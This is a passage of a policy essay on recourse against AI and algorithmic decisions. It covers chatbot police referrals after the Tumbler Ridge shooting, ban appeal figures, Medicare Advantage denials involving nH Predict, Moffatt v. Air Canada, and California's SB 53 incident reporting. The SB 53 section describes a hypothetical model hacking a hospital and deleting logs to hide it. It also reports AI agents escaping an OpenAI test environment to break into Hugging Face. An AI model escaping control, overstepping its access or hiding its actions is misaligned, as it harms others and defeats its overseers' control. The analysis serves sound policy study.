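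Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June, would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

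In September the province sued OpenAI in San Francisco for negligence. It alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that management refused, and argues that one phone call could have prevented the deaths. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Whether a call would have been enough depends on what the police could lawfully have done with the information in June 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

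The conversations would show how close the case came to the threshold, but OpenAI refused to give them to the province. An American journalist revealed some of them later in September, and the federal government then spoke of "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). By the end of October, OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*).

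### Missed threats and wrongful reports

A looser threshold catches more future attackers but also sends the police to more harmless people. Because attackers are so rare, harmless people make up nearly all the reports under any realistic rule. Suppose that reviewers examine 100,000 accounts flagged for violence in a year, and that 20 of the owners will go on to attack someone:

| Rule | Future attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
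|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 25% of attackers, wrongly reports 0.1% of the others | 5 | 100 | 4.8% |
| Medium: catches 50%, wrongly reports 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Loose: catches 80%, wrongly reports 5% | 16 | 5,000 | 0.3% |

Moving from the medium rule to the loose one identifies six more attackers but also reports another 4,000 harmless people to the police. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do with a report. A quiet check against existing police records does the person little harm, but a visit from armed officers can be traumatic or worse. The police also have limited time, and they may look at each report less carefully if they receive 5,000 instead of 1,000.

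OpenAI has made a version of this argument. Edelson quotes its statement to the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That is a real harm, but it seems small next to eight deaths. The company has since loosened its criteria.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, makes the broader privacy objection in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026). He accepts that reporting the attacker would have been better in hindsight. But he argues that a duty to report at a lower threshold would push companies to watch their users more closely, and that the same logic would apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online. People who expect surveillance may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, so nobody could direct them to help. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms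 Act* (2026), use the same facts to argue for regulating chatbots immediately.

In response to privacy concerns, OpenAI says that its reviewers see only limited information, under confidentiality rules, and that only a small subset of cases reaches the in-depth investigation that may end in a referral. As an alternative to involving the police, it is also developing a feature, announced in April 2026, that would let adults name a trusted contact for it to notify when they may need support. Involving a relative is much less frightening than involving the police, but a relative is less able to take away a gun.

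Geist wants companies to publish their standards for reporting users and to count the reports every year. In the letter, O'Leary promised work on transparency about police referrals, but OpenAI's transparency page still has no figure for them, so outsiders cannot tell even roughly how many police reports the new criteria produce each year. OpenAI does count requests from governments, and its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months.

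### How a banned user appeals

A banned Claude user can appeal by logging in with the closed account and filling in a form, and Anthropic's safeguards team then looks into the case. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* promises a reply as soon as possible but sets no deadline. People banned for breaking the usage policy can still log in to export their data, including past conversations, or delete the account. OpenAI also accepts appeals against its bans and says it reviews them to confirm the outcome.

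Anthropic has published half-yearly totals since 2024. The first row below comes from its *Platform Security* (2025), the second from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the third from the January 2026 edition of the same page. The last two columns are calculated from the other three.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of bans appealed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
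| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The rates are approximate, since Anthropic may receive an appeal in one period and decide it in the next.

In the latest period, about one ban in 29 led to an appeal, and roughly one appeal in nine succeeded. Anthropic therefore reversed fewer than 0.4% of its bans, but the share of wrongful bans could be higher because some wrongly banned users may not have appealed. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans, rather than the 42,000 that Anthropic reversed.

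There are reasons to expect a figure well below 1.2 million. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, and someone running hundreds of fake accounts may simply open more. But an innocent person may also open a new account or switch to another chatbot. Anthropic's own staff also decide the appeals, so any ban they wrongly uphold counts as correct. Appeals against insurance denials raise the same problem, and people who give up on those have much more to lose.

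The overturn rate more than tripled between the last two periods. Anthropic could have banned users more carelessly or reviewed appeals more generously, or one faulty classifier could have banned a large group of people whom the company later let back in. Bans rose almost eightfold over the same time, and Anthropic does not break them down by cause. The total includes both people who signed up from a country where Claude is unavailable and people who planned crimes, so a single error rate does not describe either group well.

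An audit could settle much of this. Independent reviewers could estimate the share of wrongful bans to within about two percentage points by examining 1,000 bans chosen at random, including those that nobody appealed. They could also report separately on bans for violence, since these may matter to the police and can damage someone's reputation if they are mistaken.

OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals. The company files its European complaint figures in separate spreadsheets. These are hard to interpret because, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company may count several actions against a single piece of content and records some warnings as suspensions. Adding up the suspensions would therefore overstate how many people lost their accounts.

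### Independent dispute bodies in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, users of online platforms in the EU can challenge a decision about their posts or account without going to court. They can complain to the platform, which must review its decision, or take the dispute to an independent body that a national authority has certified. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. They are usually free or cheap for the user, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. Their decisions do not bind the platform, which only has to engage with them in good faith.

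Platforms changed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the Digital Services Act's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard combined the largest platforms' filings for the second half of 2025 and found an overall rate of 39%, with individual platforms ranging from under 10% at YouTube to over 90% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Anthropic's rate of 10.6% is near the bottom of that range. Its bans may be more accurate, or its reviewers may be less willing to admit mistakes. The cases also differ, because it is easier to decide whether to restore a shop's product listing than whether a private conversation was a threat.

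The independent bodies produce even higher rates, but their headline figures need care. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers just over 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In about 7,400 of them the social media platform failed to supply the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. These are the results with and without the defaults:

| Appeals Centre Europe's decisions | Number | Decided against the platform |
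|---|---|---|
| All decisions, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |
| Decisions after reviewing the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| Account suspensions after reviewing the content | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The last row is the closest comparison with a chatbot ban, but its evidence is the weakest. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but was given the content in fewer than 150 of them, and platforms may have supplied it more readily when they expected to win. Across all the bodies, Maynard counts 7,770 decisions, 85.5% of them against the platforms, but that total probably includes many default decisions too.

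A favourable decision often changes nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. Users who complained about TikTok ultimately got what they wanted in 69% of cases, compared with less than 7% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which is also slow for somebody who needs the account to earn a living.

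Few users take their disputes to an independent body. Maynard counted one independent dispute for roughly every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do not tell users clearly enough that these bodies exist.

It is doubtful whether someone banned from ChatGPT or Claude can use this system. Appeals Centre Europe handles only social media, and none of the nine bodies lists either chatbot by name, though a few accept disputes about any online platform. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's risks and undergo independent audits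 every year. But the Act's text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, places the right to an independent dispute body among the duties for online platforms, and the Act treats search engines as a separate category. The designation alone therefore probably doesn't give a banned ChatGPT user that right.

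## Appealing a decision made with an algorithm: Medicare Advantage denials

A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for care often has no alternative, because the care is expensive and urgently needed, whereas someone wrongly banned from one chatbot can use another. Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its members now belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for a fixed payment per member. An insurer therefore keeps more money when its members use less care, although it must cover whatever traditional Medicare would.

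Nearly every Medicare Advantage member needs the plan's approval in advance for some services, usually expensive ones. Insurers call this prior authorization, and some now use prediction tools in the process.

### How nH Predict enters a decision

After a hospital stay, an older patient may need weeks of nursing or physical therapy, known as post-acute care. A company called naviHealth manages this care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. UnitedHealth Group owns both companies, and in 2024 it changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) describes naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care that person should need.

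The estimate can influence whether and where to admit the patient. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 shows a care coordinator using nH Predict to find the "optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. The estimate can also influence when to stop paying for a patient who is already in a nursing facility.

UnitedHealth describes the tool as a guide and says it does not make coverage decisions. Critics argue that staff had little freedom to depart from it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats a report by the news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of their projected length. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average over many patients, it would leave more room for individual differences, but Potter writes that employees who missed the goal risked discipline.

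### The stages of appeal

A patient whose plan refuses a service in advance, or a doctor acting for the patient, can take the case through five stages:

1. The plan reconsiders its decision, within 72 hours if the case is urgent.
2. If the plan upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.
3. An administrative law judge hears it, provided enough money is at stake.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council reviews the judge's decision.
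5. A federal court can hear the case if the amount in dispute is larger still.

The route is different for a patient already in a nursing facility. The plan must give written notice at least two days before it stops paying. The patient then has until noon on the day before coverage ends to request a fast review by an independent organisation. Someone who may be weak or confused therefore has about a day to act.

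A patient who wins an appeal may keep their care only briefly, because the plan can later issue another notice ending it. In July 2026 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients had received a new notice after winning such an appeal, and how soon it came. National prior authorization statistics do not include this information, because they count requests for care rather than decisions to end it.

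### What share of denials is corrected

The share of denials that appeals correct is easy to calculate:

corrected share = share of denials appealed × overturn rate

In 2024, the most recent year with all the necessary figures, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total, according to the health-policy research organisation KFF (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials in full or in part. Insurers therefore reversed 9.3% of all denials on appeal (0.115 × 0.807), or about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were never appealed.

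The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has published separate figures covering post-acute care in June 2024. They come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

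| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Overturn rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice that for either of the other two, but the share of denials corrected is fairly similar across all three. Patients denied a nursing facility nearly always win on appeal, but fewer than one in five appeal. Even for those who won, the initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

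KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that six large insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. The 2025 figures omit the appeal rate, but if patients appealed as often as in 2024, insurers would have reversed 7.7% of all denials.

These results don't prove that insurers became stricter in 2025. KFF weighted them by each insurer's membership, while the 2024 rate is a share of all requests. UnitedHealth receives relatively few requests per member and denies many of them, so weighting by membership raises the average denial rate. Under a rule proposed in 2026, insurers would have to publish the numbers used to calculate their percentages.

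### Two limits of these figures

The figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm was involved. In a sworn statement to a court, naviHealth said it does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals, where denial rates are highest. UnitedHealthcare denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. If the statement is right, nH Predict cannot have caused that difference, though other software might have.

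For nursing facilities, naviHealth processed half of all requests and denied 14% of them, while insurers that did the work themselves denied 11% and other contractors 9%. Insurers later reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. The tool may have contributed to naviHealth's higher denial rate, but so may the company's instructions to staff or a different mix of patients.

The second limit also applies to account bans: appealed cases are not a random sample, and strong ones are probably overrepresented. Suppose that insurers deny 1,000 requests for nursing facilities. At the rates above, patients appeal 180 and win 171, and nobody contests the other 820. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the result depends on how many of the 820 were also mistaken:

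| Share of uncontested denials that were wrong | All wrong denials | Share of wrong denials corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 100% |
| Half the rate among appealed denials (47.5%) | about 560 | 30% |
| The same rate as among appealed denials (95%) | 950 | 18% |

A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. KFF also points out that an insurer may reverse a denial to keep the case from going to the independent reviewer, because losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating.

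For an April 2022 report, the inspector general examined a random sample of denials by 15 large insurers during one week of June 2019. Of the denied prior authorization requests, 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the share of appealed denials overturned the same year, which was above 80%, so most denials that nobody appealed were probably correct. But if the 13% rate also held for the 4.1 million denials in 2024, insurers would have denied about 530,000 requests that met the rules. Subtracting the 380,000 reversals would not give the number left uncorrected, because some of the reversed denials had been correct based on the documents first submitted.

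### The Senate investigation

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several forms of automation.

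In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model for handling requests and found that it shortened reviews and increased denials. According to committee minutes, denials rose because of evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. That could be true, and a tool that finds real errors should change some decisions. But the committee tentatively approved the model the next month, and the summary of its minutes does not mention any check of whether the extra denials would be upheld on appeal.

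In December 2022 a company working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct weak denials before sending them. It could also use them to deny care to people who were unlikely to object, in which case a low number of appeals would result from the system's design. The report documents a meeting to explore the idea, which is much weaker evidence than a deployed system.

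The other two insurers, Humana and CVS, show that denials can rise without a prediction tool, and that insurers can use such tools to save money as well as to make accurate decisions. Humana's denial rate for long-term care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions for the people who reviewed requests. CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that it threatened profits by approving too many cases. In 2021 CVS deployed an AI system to reduce spending on nursing facilities. It first expected the system to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

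The subcommittee's staff acknowledged that they could not separate the effect of software from that of human discretion, but said the data were troubling either way. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of nursing-facility requests in 2022 and still denied 12.9% in June 2024. It reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients appealed. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, cited these figures in the July 2026 letter.

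### The class action against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family appealed without success and paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate and another family sued UnitedHealth, seeking to represent other patients as well. They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement.

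The lawsuit claims that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, and this figure has been widely repeated. Potter, a critic of insurers, explains that it is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, so it has the selection problem described above. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. KFF's rate is 11.5%, but that is a share of denials, and the 0.2% may be a share of all patients, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

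In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the court can examine whether they did. Both claims depend on that wording, so an insurer that had promised less might have avoided them.

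The *Order* (2026) issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. The plaintiffs will also get records on how the company assessed, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care, but not the source code or underlying data. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of current and former employees had taken part in issuing the notices that end coverage. The company may use this to argue that people made the decisions, but the number of people involved does not show how freely they could disagree with the tool.

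UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies liability and nearly all the allegations. It accepts that Lokken's plan did not cover his care after the denial. It also says a class action would be inappropriate. The court had not approved one when the answer was filed.

In May, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and invited proposals for others, and Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September. Even under the May timetable, a trial would come more than five years after Lokken's insurer stopped paying.

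### Rules that require a clinician's judgement

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. Plans must consider each patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. The agency that runs Medicare told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but that the prediction alone cannot justify ending coverage.

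California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is similar. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer's AI tool must use the person's own history and circumstances, not just data about a group. That would rule out ending someone's care merely because similar patients had recovered by then. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, as it did most of the claims against UnitedHealth, so SB 1120 mainly helps Californians with other kinds of insurance.

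Both sets of rules are hard for outsiders to enforce. A patient who receives a denial signed by a doctor cannot tell whether the doctor studied the file for half an hour or accepted a recommendation in seconds. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that doctors at the insurer Cigna could deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna is contesting the case.

### General rights to an explanation and a review

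In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

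The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding. By the same reasoning, a predicted length of stay might count as a decision if an insurer nearly always followed it.

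In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which personal data the check had used and how they had led to the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

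Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk AI system played and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. It does not give them a right to have the decision changed. The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before then. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention private insurers' decisions on individual treatments, so the right may not cover those decisions.

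Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that offered an appeal with human review. The legislature delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, people who receive an adverse decision can get an explanation, correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The "commercially reasonable" condition may exclude many of the low-cost, high-volume decisions that companies most want to automate.

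### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

These rights do little good if the reviewer repeats the computer's mistake. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

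Reviewers may still follow a faulty model even when its output is explained to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73% accurate. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added images highlighting what the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Patients might make better use of an explanation than these clinicians did, because they know facts about themselves that a reviewer does not.

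Reviewers can also err by ignoring good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that an AI tool did not improve radiologists' average accuracy, even though the tool alone outperformed most of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight. Suppose a tool gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors, but also overrides 5% of the 900 correct decisions, removes 50 errors and adds 45.

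The most encouraging evidence comes from real work rather than an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. An insurer's reviewer may have less time and an incentive to agree with the algorithm.

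Medicare Advantage appeals are a large but imperfect test of human review. Insurers say that people make every final denial, and federal rules require a clinician's review. If the insurers are right and the rules are followed, human reviewers had already approved the appealed nursing-facility denials, 95% of which insurers then reversed. On appeal, the reviewer is a new person, often has more documents, and knows that an independent body will see the case next. Any of these differences could explain the reversals, but an organisation can build all three into its first review, at least for a random sample of denials.

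Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight expected of them. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that a form of oversight works before relying on it. An insurer could test its reviewers by putting deliberately wrong predictions in some files and measuring how many they catch.

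### A small claim against Air Canada

Recourse is simpler when an AI system has given someone false information and the loss is a known sum. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It later admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and offered a C$200 voucher.

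Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims tribunal that people can use without a lawyer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, in effect treating it as a separate legal entity, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected both arguments. It found that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that a customer has no reason to check one part against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812, including interest and fees, about 15 months after the ticket purchase.

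## Incident plans and the duty to report: California's SB 53

Jake Moffatt could show the tribunal what Air Canada's chatbot had told him, but when an AI model misbehaves inside the company that built it, outsiders may have no evidence unless the company tells them. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to report the most serious incidents to the state. The biggest of these companies must also publish and follow a plan for responding to such incidents.

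### Four kinds of reportable incident

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year counts as "large" and has extra duties. Only a few companies may meet both thresholds now, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), but the number could grow quickly by 2030.

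The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Compromised weights.** Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to murder, assault, extortion or theft.
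- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer must report the incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

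Both deadlines run from discovery, so a report can be on time and still describe an old incident. A company that takes 60 days to notice a problem and 15 to report it informs the state on day 75. The 24-hour rule also seems to have a gap, because it applies to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already happened. An out-of-control model that is about to cause its first injury may therefore not trigger the rule, unless it has also deceived its developer.

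A report must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to state when the problem began, when staff noticed it or when they stopped it, so Cal OES may be unable to work out how long detection and containment took. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. The US vehicle-safety regulator required much more information from Cruise, and still learned that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian only because it had asked for the video.

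### One incident in several versions

Suppose an unreleased model is working on its developer's own software. It breaks into a hospital's computers to use their processing power, and the hospital cancels operations for two days at a cost of $4 million. Nobody is hurt, and the model's activity logs record everything it did.

The developer probably has no duty to report this. Nobody touched the model's weights. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but $4 million is 0.4% of the $1 billion threshold. The developer did lose control of the model, but without causing an injury, and the model did not hide anything. Small changes to the story alter the answer:

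| Change | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's condition worsens because of a cancelled operation | Probably | Loss of control caused bodily injury, if doctors can establish the link |
| The model deletes log entries to hide the break-in | Arguable | It deceived its developer, but the incident must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| It deletes log entries in a test of whether it would do so | No | The law exempts tests designed to provoke deception |
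| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| After release, the model tells a user to stop a vital medicine, and the user dies | Probably not | The developer had not lost control of the model, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe |

The legislature deliberately narrowed the law. According to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". As a result, if criminals stole one of the world's most capable models, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES until somebody was injured.

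SB 53 also leaves out most of the known harms involving chatbots. The Tumbler Ridge shooting happened after the law took effect, but it killed eight people and injured 27, below the threshold of 50. A shooting by a human attacker isn't on the list of catastrophic conduct either. Sycophantic answers and sexualised images of children would not qualify, however many users they reached, unless they led to one of the listed harms.

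The deception rule is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, and it is the hardest to interpret. Its first serious test came in July 2026, after AI agents left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found the answer less clear. The agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have used every available means to finish their task without trying to deceive. The exemption for tests probably did not apply, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet because the break-in had caused little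 financial damage and no injury.

Their main objection is that SB 53 makes developers decide whether a model was being deceptive, or whether its behaviour points to a wider danger, before they report it. Often nobody can tell without a detailed investigation, and a reporting law is supposed to bring that information to the government. A developer who is honestly unsure also has an obvious reason to decide that no report is needed.

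### Secrecy, penalties and the first year

The public cannot request incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report of anonymised totals. Because the law covers so few companies, Cal OES may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

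Some secrecy is reasonable, because a report may describe a weakness that others could exploit, and companies are likely to write more frankly if competitors cannot read their reports. But secrecy also means that a developer's customers or neighbours may never learn of an incident, even if the developer reported it correctly.

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

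Outsiders cannot yet tell how well companies comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Rob Bonta, the attorney general, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident. He would find it hard to obtain a penalty for failing to report, because the state's emergency office has said there was nothing to report. He would have a better case if he found that OpenAI had broken its published safety plan or misled the public about catastrophic risk, since SB 53 penalises both.

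The law was meant to generate evidence for later policy, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing it. By that standard, its reporting rules failed an important test in July, because legislators learned what had happened through voluntary company disclosures.

OpenAI fought an earlier California safety bill but has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended wider incident reporting and a state power to order shutdowns in an emergency. California will probably need new legislation for either. Its officials can only recommend changes to SB 53's definitions, while New York's regulator can make detailed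 rules itself, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

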